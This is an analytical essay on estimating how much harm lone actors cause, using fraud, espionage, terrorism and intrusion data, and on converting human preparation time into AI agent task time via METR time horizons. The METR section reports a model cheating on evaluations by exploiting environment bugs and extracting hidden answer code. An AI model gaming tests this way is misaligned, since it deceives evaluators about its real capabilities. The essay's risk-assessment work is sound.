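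Unauthorised access to a computer network can last from hours to years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion investigated by the security company Mandiant in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Some intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. Logs typically go back only 90 days, so the evidence of how the intruder got in has often disappeared by the time anyone finds a long intrusion. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

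### Harm blamed on something else

People may also notice the harm without realising that one person caused it. If they mistake arson for an electrical fault, the fire goes into the accident statistics, where an analyst searching lists of attacks won't find it. If they blame a gang for a lone thief's work, the case goes into a dataset of groups, which records the loss correctly but gets the number of actors wrong. If they blame nobody, the case remains unsolved.

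The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, shows that harm can be known for years before its cause is found. According to a timeline from the broadcaster KRDO, the CIA and FBI learned in the late 1980s that the Soviets had arrested a number of double agents and executed some of them. The FBI began investigating Ames in May 1993 and arrested him in February 1994. Ames would probably fail a strict single-actor rule, because he worked for a foreign service and his wife also went to prison.

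The damage in unsolved cases is known, so an analyst can put limits on their effect on the estimate. Suppose there are 90 known frauds by single actors, of which 9 cost at least $1 million, and 30 unsolved frauds, of which 6 cost that much. Leaving out the unsolved frauds gives an exceedance probability of 10%, and including all of them gives 12.5%. The widest limits come from assuming that single actors committed only the six large unsolved frauds, which gives 15.6%, or only the 24 small ones, which gives 7.9%.

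### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Capture–recapture applies the same idea to lists of cases. Suppose the police have a list of 60 frauds, insurers have a list of 50, and 20 frauds are on both. The police list then contains 40% of the insurers' cases. If it also contains 40% of all frauds, there are 60/0.4 = 150 frauds in total. In general,

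total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different frauds, so an estimated 60 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, but conspicuous cases tend to appear on both. HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, a commentary by a human rights statistics group, raised this objection to an official American estimate of deaths during arrests. Victims whom the media noticed may also have been more likely to appear in the homicide reports that formed the other list. Lists can also overlap too much because they draw on the same source. In either case, the estimate is too low.

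The error can be large. Suppose there are 350 frauds, 50 of them conspicuous and 300 obscure. Each list contains 30 of the conspicuous frauds, and 18 are on both. The police list also has 30 obscure frauds and the insurers' list has 20, with 2 in common. The lists again have 60 and 50 cases and share 20, so the formula still gives a total of 150. That would leave 60 frauds on neither list, but there are actually 260.

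Applying the formula separately to each type would correctly give 30 × 30/18 = 50 conspicuous frauds and 30 × 20/2 = 300 obscure ones. However, the second figure depends on just two shared cases. It would be 600 with one and 200 with three.

Dependence between the lists can be expressed as an odds ratio, θ, which compares the odds that a case is on list B if it is on list A with the odds if it isn't. The number of cases on neither list is then

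hidden cases = θ × (cases only on A × cases only on B) / cases on both

For these lists, that is θ × 40 × 30/20, or 60θ. If the lists are independent, θ = 1, and in the example with 350 frauds θ is about 4.3. We can't estimate θ from two lists, because we already need their three counts to estimate the total and the share that each list covers.

Other errors push the estimate up. If an analyst misses 5 of the 20 frauds that appear on both lists, the estimated total rises from 150 to 200. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, addressed this problem in lists of patients, where incorrect details or typing errors hide some matches. They adapted a method from animal studies in which some animals lose their tags. The estimate is also too high if victims who claim on their insurance tend not to go to the police, because fewer frauds then appear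 on both lists.

The police files listed 806 Maoist attacks in Andhra Pradesh, including 87% to 91% of the attacks in each media database. If the files covered the same share of all attacks, the total number of attacks was between 886 and 926. The true number is probably higher, because the police and the press were both more likely to miss attacks in which nobody died.

With three or more lists, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between them. Lum, Price and colleagues (2010) averaged over several models that do this to estimate violence in Casanare, Colombia, from 1998 to 2007. They estimated 5,832 killings (95% interval 3,822 to 9,332) and 2,345 disappearances (1,221 to 4,901). The interval for disappearances is wider relative to the estimate. Even with many lists, some assumption about dependence remains untestable, because nobody has counted the cases missing from all of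 them.

### A sudden rise in scrutiny

Another approach is to study people or organisations that suddenly came under much closer examination for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. If investigators then find three times as much fraud among them as elsewhere, investigators normally detect at most a third of all fraud.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after the scandal at its client Enron, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and investors betting against the companies, had strong reasons to look for old problems. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before the end of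 November 2001, too early for the new scrutiny to have deterred it.

The share of companies caught is the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. If fraud was equally common in both groups, it cancels out of the ratio. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

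| Measure of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounting restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the American securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues think the last two rates are too high. New auditors had little chance of spotting an undisclosed price-fixing scheme, for example. Their best estimate, which combines the first two measures, is 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. This is still an upper bound on the detection rate, because some fraud at the former Andersen clients probably stayed hidden. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at those clients, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put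 the rate at one quarter.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, although some of those measures count only misconduct that somebody detected. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio should have been close to 1. It was 0.98 for enforcement releases, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for class actions. The class action ratio is not significantly different from 1, but with only 53 cases the test could easily miss a real difference.

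The most direct measure also rests on few cases. The 21 frauds exposed through auditors and the 29% rate imply 7 cases at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies. One fewer case at the former clients would have raised the rate to 34%.

The one-third figure does not apply directly to lone embezzlers, because corporate fraud often involves several executives, the cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, and restatements need not involve fraud. A similar study of single actors might use a bank that unexpectedly audits every account at some of its branches but not others.

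### Cases still waiting to surface

Recent years always look quieter than they were, because some of their cases have not yet come to light. Insurers estimate these missing cases from the delays in earlier years. They arrange cases by the period when the act occurred and the time until someone reported it:

expected cases from period i reported after delay j = N_i × s_j

N_i is the total number of cases in period i, and s_j is the share of cases discovered after delay j. If 80% of cases are discovered within a year and 40 are known after a year, the estimated total is 50.

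Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, applied this method to data breaches in eight American states that require organisations to report them. At least 80% of breaches reached the authorities within a year of occurring, and 90% within 18 months. The number of reported breaches fell after 2020, but the total rose when the estimated missing cases were included.

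But delays can change. The average share of breaches reported in the same quarter they occurred fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021. If 15 breaches were reported in the quarter they occurred, the estimated total for that quarter would be about 50 if the share were 30%, but about 100 if it were 15%. The delay also includes both the time to discover a breach and the time to report it, and most of the states did not record these separately.

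A victim may also discover a breach and keep quiet. Avanzi and colleagues cite official Australian figures showing that notifications rose by 712% in the first year of mandatory reporting. If the number of breaches stayed the same, organisations had previously reported only about one in eight. Breach reports also need regrouping before they can describe single actors, because one intrusion at a shared supplier can lead each of its customers to file a separate report.

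In espionage, the delay before discovery is long enough to distort trends. Herbig found that 37% of American spies who started before 1980 continued for at least five years, compared with 26% of those who started in the 1980s and 18% of those who started between 1990 and 2015. Herbig calls this decline heartening for counterespionage, but spies who started in 2012 could not have had a five-year career by 2015, and those who started in 1995 and were still undetected are missing from the data.

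Suppose two spies start every year from 1990 to 2015, one who is caught after a year and one who is caught after twenty. By the end of 2015, the authorities would have caught 25 of the short-term spies but only the six long-term spies who started by 1995. Long careers would make up 19% of the known cases, although their true share is half. The delay in catching long-term spies can't explain much of the drop in the 1980s, because even a spy who started in 1989 had 26 years to be caught.

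Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, corrected for this effect by dividing each plot's likelihood by the chance that the plot would end within the study period. From 30 plots between 2001 and 2011, by groups as well as individuals, he estimated an average duration of 270 days, or 0.74 years. He then calculated how many were under way at any time:

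cases in progress = new cases per year × average duration in years

At about 3.06 plots a year, that gives 2.26, or 2.64 after adding five plots whose starting dates he could not establish. The estimate leaves out plots that people abandoned before anyone noticed them.

The same formula gives the number of undiscovered intrusions or frauds at any time if the duration runs until discovery. It requires the average duration, not the median. Suppose 100 intrusions start each year, 90 of which last 14 days and 10 of which last 400. The average is 53 days, so about 14 intrusions are undiscovered at any time, and 11 of these are the long ones. Using the median of 14 days would give only about four.

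### Successes that leave no trace

None of these methods can count a kind of success that never appears on any list. Capture–recapture gives the same total whether there are no such cases or a thousand. Closer scrutiny doesn't help if the act leaves no evidence, and discovery delay can't be measured for an act that nobody ever discovers.

The total harm sometimes limits how much damage undiscovered successes could have done. If a company keeps accurate records and can account for all but $2 million of its stock losses, undiscovered theft of stock can't exceed $2 million. Death registers can similarly put an upper limit on estimates of hidden killings. Copied secrets have no such limit, because copying leaves nothing missing.

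### Whether undiscovered offenders are more dangerous

The people who get caught may be less skilled than those who don't. Suppose investigators catch 60 of 80 unskilled fraudsters and 5 of 20 skilled ones. Skilled fraudsters then make up 8% of known offenders but 43% of undiscovered ones. If 30% of skilled fraudsters and 5% of unskilled ones take at least $1 million, the exceedance probability is 7% among the known cases, 16% among the undiscovered ones and 10% overall.

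The known cases in Herbig's data vary widely in competence. In the 1980s, many young enlisted men volunteered as spies to make money, and the authorities stopped 39% of that decade's spies before they passed on anything. Of those who started before 1980, 91% succeeded in passing information. An estimate based only on the 1980s cases would understate what a careful spy could do.

Undiscovered cases are also likely to be smaller, since a large loss gives people more reason to investigate. Dyck and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, put the cost of a corporate fraud at 25% of the company's share value if it is detected and 11% if it is not. Including undetected frauds lowers the average cost from 25% to 16%. But the 25% is the fall in value when the fraud becomes public, so the discovery itself may cause part of the difference.

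### Reporting a range

The result should therefore be a range, with the assumptions behind each end. If d is the share of cases that are known, then

P(harm ≥ x) = d × P(harm ≥ x | known) + (1 − d) × P(harm ≥ x | hidden)

The table applies this to the 90 frauds on the two lists, again supposing that 9 of them cost at least $1 million. It shows the chance that a successful fraud costs that much.

| Assumption about the lists | Hidden frauds | No hidden fraud is that large | Hidden frauds are like known ones | Hidden frauds are twice as likely to be that large |
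|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (θ = 1) | 60 | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Both favour conspicuous cases (θ ≈ 4.3) | 260 | 3% | 10% | 17% |

The range of 3% to 17% comes from different assumptions, not from chance variation in the data, so it is not a confidence interval. Both rows also assume that every fraud had some chance of reaching a list. A third list could narrow the estimate of how many frauds are hidden, but learning how large they are requires finding a sample of them.

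## Estimating harm for each time window and resource level

Once the cases are coded, an analyst can sort them into a table of four time windows by four resource levels. Each of the sixteen cells should contain the number of attempts, the median harm, the probability that harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and an interval around that probability. The threshold should be the same in every cell, for example $1 million or ten deaths. The probability is needed alongside the median because the median is zero in any cell where more than half of the attempts fail.

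### The cells that fraud data can fill

The main evidence for financial losses is ACFE's 2026 survey. It covers only the privileged-access row, because everyone in it stole from their own employer. For all frauds together, losses rise with duration like this:

| Duration | Share of frauds | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
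| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The median loss grows roughly in proportion to a fraud's duration, at about $8,000 to $15,000 a month. But duration poorly predicts the loss from any single fraud. The middle half of all losses ranges from $22,000 to $600,000, a 27-fold range. If losses are roughly log-normal, the middle half of losses among frauds of similar duration still spans about a 21-fold range.

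The number of perpetrators and their rank also matter:

| Perpetrators | Cases | Median duration | Median loss | Loss that one case in four reached | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,050 | 12 months | $55,000 | $250,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 373 | 12 months | $125,000 | $580,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 631 | 12 months | $324,000 | $1,600,000 | $27,000 |
| Employee | 838 | 8 months | $50,000 | $305,000 | $6,300 |
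| Manager | 845 | 14 months | $125,000 | $564,000 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 333 | 23 months | $475,000 | $3,200,000 | $20,700 |

Groups and lone perpetrators have the same median duration, so groups cause larger losses by taking money faster.

ACFE does not publish losses by duration for lone perpetrators, so filling their cells takes some assumptions. Suppose their frauds have the same mix of durations as all frauds, and that their typical loss is the same fraction of the overall one at every duration (55/104, or 53%). If losses within a duration group are log-normal with median m, then

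P(loss ≥ $1 million) = 1 − Φ((ln 1,000,000 − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published quartiles imply a σ of about 2.0 within each duration group. Averaging over the groups gives the following table, in which each filled cell shows the number of frauds, the median loss, and the chance of a loss of at least $1 million with its 95% interval.

| Resource level | Under a day | A day to a month | A month to a year | Over a year |
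|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | No cases | No cases | No cases | No cases |
| Specialised skill or tools | No cases | No cases | No cases | No cases |
| Privileged access | Merged into "a month to a year" | Merged into "a month to a year" | About 590; $31,000; 5% (3–6%) | About 460; $140,000; 19% (15–22%) |
| Control of a large system | No cases | No cases | No cases | No cases |

ACFE's survey, one of the largest fraud surveys in the world, therefore fills two cells, one of which combines three time windows because the survey's shortest duration group runs up to six months. As a check, the same method applied to all frauds puts 19% at $1 million or more, compared with the reported 20%.

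The intervals cover only chance variation, which is the smallest problem here. The survey contains no failed attempts, and each examiner described only their largest recent case. ACFE also asked how many frauds each examiner had investigated in the past two years. 41% had investigated five or fewer and 29% more than twenty, and the median examiner had investigated between six and ten. If every examiner had investigated eight, and 20% of the largest cases caused losses above $1 million, then only 1 − 0.8^(1/8), or 2.8%, of all frauds would have caused losses that large. The 5% and 19% are therefore probably several times too high, even before counting failed attempts.

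In frauds that falsify a company's accounts, the recorded loss is the size of the misstatement, which may be far more than anyone took. The published figures also contain misprints. For banking, the 25th percentile is listed as $115,000 and the median as $100,000, but a 25th percentile can't be higher than the median.

### Cells with few cases or none

The simplest way to fix a sparse cell is to merge it with a neighbour. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, provides an example. It covers 504 plots in the United States by individuals and groups, and the researchers could measure planning time for 262 of them.

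| Planning time | Plots | Fully or partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0–21 days | 60 | 83% |
| 22–90 days | 47 | 66% |
| 91–120 days | 16 | 38% |
| Over 120 days | 139 | 60% |

Plots of 91 to 120 days look unusually likely to fail, but there are only 16 of them. Six succeeded, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 15% to 65%. Merging this group with the longer plots gives 89 successes out of 155, or 57%. This figure is more stable, but it would hide any real dip at three to four months.

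A hierarchical model is a compromise between merging cells and keeping them apart. It assumes that neighbouring cells have similar but not identical rates, and pulls each cell's estimate towards its neighbours. A simple version is

estimate = (y + k × m) / (n + k)

where y of the n attempts in the cell had the outcome, m is the rate among the neighbours, and k is the number of attempts that the neighbours' evidence is worth. The two neighbouring groups of plots have a combined success rate of 61%. With k = 20, the estimate for the 16 plots rises from 38% to 51%. A cell with 500 attempts would barely move. The full model estimates k from the data, and k comes out large if the cells differ no more than chance would produce.

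For the whole table, the model can give each time window and each resource level its own effect:

log-odds of large harm = average + time effect + resource effect + cell's own deviation

This produces an estimate even for a cell with no attempts, by adding the effects of its row and column. Such an estimate is reasonable in the middle of the table but risky in the bottom row, because frauds by clerks and managers are weak evidence of how much the sole administrator of a national payment network could take.

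The third option is to report a bound. Suppose a cell has 150 attempts and none caused harm above x. If the true chance per attempt is p, the probability of seeing no such case is (1 − p)^150. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

so a rate of about 2% is still possible at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. With 14 attempts the bound is 19%, and with no attempts it is 100%. Even 2% may be little comfort, because among 10,000 future attempts it would mean 200 cases above x.

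Data on lone attackers show why the bound is better than an estimate of zero. *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2010) identified 74 lone attackers in fifteen countries, nearly all since 1968. The deadliest had killed 18 people and the next deadliest 10. Simple counting would have put the chance of more than 18 deaths at zero, while the bound was 4%. Six years later, Omar Mateen killed far more than 18 people in the United States, one of the fifteen countries.

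Averages are especially unreliable in small cells. *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Policy Paper 2* (Palombi and Gomis, 2016) reports that the 19% of perpetrators in the European lone-actor database who had military training caused 29% of the deaths. They therefore killed about 1.7 times as many people each as the untrained perpetrators did. But Anders Breivik alone caused 39% of the deaths, more than the whole trained group, so he must be in the untrained group. Without him, the trained perpetrators killed nearly four times as many people each as the untrained. An exceedance probability is less sensitive to him because he counts as one case, however many people he killed.

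### Borrowing from attacks by groups

Groups carry out most recorded terrorist attacks, but using group cases to fill the lone-actor cells could overstate the harm. Schuurman and colleagues cite an average of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.60 for groups, which would make group attacks about 2.6 times as deadly.

The figures come from a 2012 book by Spaaij. Gartenstein-Ross (2014) explains in *What Does the Recent Spate of Lone Wolf Terrorist Attacks Mean* that the book covers 198 attacks by 88 people from 1968 to 2010, and that the 1.6 is the average for all terrorist attacks in the same countries, including those by lone actors. Lone attacks were only 1.8% of the total, so removing them raises the average only to 1.62. Including Breivik has a larger effect. His attacks came a year after the data end, and adding them as a single case would raise the lone-actor average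 from 0.62 to 1.0.

The estimate also depends on whether harm is counted per attack or per person. On average, the 88 people each killed about 1.4 others over their whole campaigns. Another START study found that lone actors in the United States stayed free for an average of over 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Lone actors therefore had more time to attack repeatedly, and a per-attack figure doesn't capture the total harm from repeated attacks.

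The comparison between organisations and lone actors also varies by country. *Deadlier in the U.S* (Phillips, 2015) covers attacks in fifteen developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Organisations' attacks were generally far more lethal than those of lone actors, but in the United States lone actors were usually deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, which makes it hard for organisations to operate. In *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (Good Authority, 2016), he adds that American lone attackers kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere, and suggests that easier access to high-capacity weapons may be one reason.

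These explanations affect the table differently. If surveillance mainly weakens groups, it explains the American ranking without changing how much harm a lone attacker can do. If weapons explain the ranking, an attacker with ordinary means can do more harm in the United States than in Europe, and an analyst should not put American and European cases in the same cell without including a term for the country.

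In *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich tried to make the comparison fairer by including only attackers who meant to kill. They used 230 fatal attacks. An attack by a formal or informal group caused just over 0.6 deaths for every death in a lone actor's attack. They call most of the differences in deaths marginal, but the gap was wider when they included injuries.

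However, choosing only fatal attacks leaves out everyone who tried to kill and failed. In the START data on 475 plots, 50% of those with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 73% of those with four or more. If the same success rates applied to attempted killings, the lone actors' lead over organised groups would shrink from about 67% per fatal attack to about 14% per attempt. This adjustment is rough because START's successes include attacks on property. Turner and colleagues also adjusted for the type of weapon, which removes any advantage groups gain from better weapons.

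### Why time and harm rise together

The table can show that people who had over a year did more harm than people who had a month, but it can't show that giving the same person eleven more months would have the same effect. Part of the link is causal, because a thief who takes $5,000 a month has taken $60,000 after a year and $120,000 after two. However, a large theft may attract attention sooner and so end earlier.

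Another part comes from differences between people and their plans. Someone who wants to do a lot of harm will often choose a plan that takes longer. In data from IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, 56% of the most sophisticated terrorist attacks involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15% of the least sophisticated. In fraud, the method affects both duration and loss. Frauds that falsify accounts last a median of 24 months and have a typical loss of $41,700 a month, while thefts of cash on hand last 9 months at $2,200 a month. Pooling the two makes time seem to increase losses more than it does. Expense fraud, by contrast, lasts longer than cash theft, at 18 months, but has a smaller monthly loss of $1,900.

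A longer plot also gives other people more time to discover it, although START's success rates did not fall steadily with planning time. Success fell more clearly with the number of preparatory acts, from 68% for plots with two or fewer to 24% for those with more than ten. This drop may partly reflect the sources, because the researchers relied heavily on indictments, and prosecutors have a reason to list every step of a plot that the police stopped.

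An analyst who looks only at successful attacks will miss the effect of plots being discovered. In this invented example, 100 people are modest and 100 are ambitious. Short plots succeed 80% of the time and long ones 60%, close to START's rates for its shortest and longest groups. A successful modest attacker harms one person and a successful ambitious attacker harms five, regardless of how long they prepared.

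| | Short preparation | Long preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Modest attackers | 80 try, 64 succeed | 20 try, 12 succeed |
| Ambitious attackers | 20 try, 16 succeed | 80 try, 48 succeed |
| Victims per success | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Victims per attempt | 1.4 | 2.5 |

In the example, longer preparation lowers a modest attacker's expected number of victims from 0.8 to 0.6 and an ambitious attacker's from 4 to 3. It still appears to multiply the harm per attempt by 1.75, because most of the ambitious people chose long plots. Counting only successful attacks raises this figure to 2.3. Comparing people with similar aims would correct the per-attempt figure, but aims are hard to observe, especially when a plot ends early.

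Real lists can leave out a large share of failures. START (2017) counted 121 jihadist-linked plots against the United States since 1993, of which only 15 fully succeeded. Of the 35 plots in Kaplan's study, 28 ended in arrest before an attack. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* covers 208 attackers who killed at least one person on American soil from 1975 to 2025. It is suitable for estimating the risk of being murdered by a terrorist, but it can't show whether longer preparation helps an attacker succeed, because it omits attackers who killed no one.

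The analyst can forecast from the association without knowing its cause, as long as future actors choose their preparation time for the same reasons as past ones. If something else sets the time available, such as a deadline or a rule that limits access to a week, the table's estimates may be wrong.

### Changing defences and old cases

The harm a person can do with a given level of resources can change over time. A bank login was worth more to a thief before banks introduced automatic monitoring, and a cheap laptop can now do work that once needed specialised equipment. Some kinds of harm by individuals, such as computer worms written by lone authors, have become rare.

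Fraud shows how such drift can affect the table. Between ACFE's 2016 and 2026 reports, the median loss fell from $150,000 to $104,000 and the median duration from 18 months to 12. Before inflation, the loss per month hardly changed, at about $8,300 and $8,700, so most of the fall came from shorter frauds. In a table that separates cases by time, this drift mainly moves cases out of the column for over a year and changes the typical loss within each column much less. Prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so the real loss per month fell by about a fifth.

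In the 2026 survey, 80% of organisations changed their controls after a fraud, so the same access would probably allow less damage a second time. Defences also differ between employers at any one time. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% monitored their data for signs of fraud, compared with 17% of smaller ones. The median loss was 53% lower where such monitoring existed, although organisations that monitor their data may also be better run in other ways. Recording each case's date and main controls makes it possible to separate these effects.

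Some apparent drift comes from changes in the records. For its first report, in 1996, ACFE required every certified examiner to submit a case from any year. Its recent surveys are voluntary and cover only recent investigations. Victims referred 69% of frauds to law enforcement in the 2008 report but 54% in the 2026 report, so an analyst who relied on court files could conclude that fraud had declined even if its frequency had stayed the same.

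Harm per attacker in lone-actor violence may have risen. Quartz's *America's lone-wolf terrorists are unpredictable in almost every regard* reports Mark Hamm's finding that American lone attackers killed or injured an average of 8.3 people each between 2011 and mid-2016, up from 2.45 in the previous decade. The article also describes a shift from protected buildings to crowded public places. But the later period is short and includes Mateen's attack, and Spaaij found no substantial evidence in data up to 2007 that lethality was rising.

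One way to handle drift is to give older cases less weight. With a half-life of h years, a case that is a years old has the weight

w = 2^(−a/h)

With h = 5, a case from five years ago counts as half a case and one from ten years ago as a quarter. Suppose the 150 attempts without a case above x happened at a steady five per year over thirty years. Their weights add up to 38, which raises the upper bound on the rate from 2% to 7.6%. With a half-life of ten years, the bound is 4.5%.

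The data rarely contain enough large cases to show which half-life is right, so the analyst should report the estimate for several. Smooth weighting suits gradual change better than sudden change. If a bank introduced a second approval for all large transfers in 2019, a theft by one clerk in 2018 is weak evidence of what a clerk could take there in 2020. Estimating the periods before and after the change separately is better, even though it leaves fewer cases in each cell.

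## Converting human preparation time into task time for an AI agent

Police files and audits record preparation in calendar days, whereas researchers measure AI agents in hours of skilled human work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in those hours, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Someone who takes three months to prepare a fraud spends most of that time asleep, at a job or waiting, so the calendar time overstates the work involved. To compare a human case with an agent's horizon, an analyst needs the task time, which is the number of hours a skilled human would need for the part of the work that the agent could do.

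### From calendar days to task hours

The conversion starts with the calendar time and narrows it to the active hours, when the person was actually working on the act. The analyst then sorts those hours into waiting, physical work, learning and cognitive work, and keeps only what an agent could do and would have to do:

task time = active hours − waiting − physical work − learning the agent can skip

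Suppose a man with no business experience spends three months preparing to sell places on a training course that does not exist. He works for 150 hours, not counting time spent waiting.

| Part of the three months | Hours | Counts as task time |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | About 2,010 | No |
| Physical work, such as visiting venues | 30 | No |
| Learning how real courses operate | 60 | No, if the agent already knows it |
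| Cognitive work, such as writing and budgeting | 60 | Yes |

The task time is 60 hours, which is 40% of his active hours and less than 3% of the calendar time. In a real case each entry would be a range. With 100 to 200 active hours and a cognitive share of 30% to 50%, the task time could be from 30 to 100 hours.

The 30 physical hours still matter, because if someone has to visit a venue and nobody does, the fraud fails however well the agent handles everything else. A success rate for the 60 hours therefore covers only the cognitive work.

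Task time also assumes a skilled worker, and the person in the record may not have been one. A professional might need only 30 hours for work that took a beginner 60. The correction is upward for an insider who has used the employer's systems for years, because a skilled outsider might need 100 hours to do what the insider did in 60.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most published horizons use a method that METR, a research non-profit, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to complete them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on its time and tokens (the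 small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h the result is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to a collection of mathematics problems. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from h and b:

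t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b)

With h = 40 hours and b = 1, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent can succeed much more often on some than on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

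The people METR times have relevant skills but no background in the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An insider who commits fraud already knows the organization, so their hours need to be scaled up before they are compared with a time horizon.

### Too few long tasks

A 60-hour task is longer than METR's earlier suite could measure. METR expected 31 of the suite's 228 tasks to take people at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

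The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs them, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon's doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024, and from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023.

Cheating can matter even more. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. In one case it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies each result to a 60-hour task, assuming b = 1.

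| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance of success on a 60-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 54% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | About 82% or more |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. For a damage distribution, counting cheating as success is too generous, because an agent that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could do the task without one. But counting it as failure may be too strict, because the agent might have managed the task honestly, and a fraudster isn't bound by the rules of a test.

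METR's November 2026 set of measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

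This weakness matters for the invented fraud because a program can check whether a budget adds up, but not whether a customer is becoming suspicious. If much of the 60 hours goes into judgments of that second kind, a horizon from software tasks will overstate the agent's chance of success.

Any conversion also needs a date, because the horizon grows with newer models. METR's original chart showed it doubling about every seven months, but METR's later estimate for models since 2023 is closer to four. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 80 hours after four months and 320 hours after a year. With b = 1, the chance of completing a 60-hour task would rise from 40% to 57% and then to 84%.

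### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible function f:

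ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β sets how strongly difficulty affects success, and f is the same for every model. The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve measures used.

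The flat stretch affects how an analyst should divide up a plan. Suppose a 25-minute task consists of five 5-minute steps, and an agent succeeds at tasks of either length 90% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the five steps gives 59%, so the plan appears much harder just because the analyst divided it into smaller steps.

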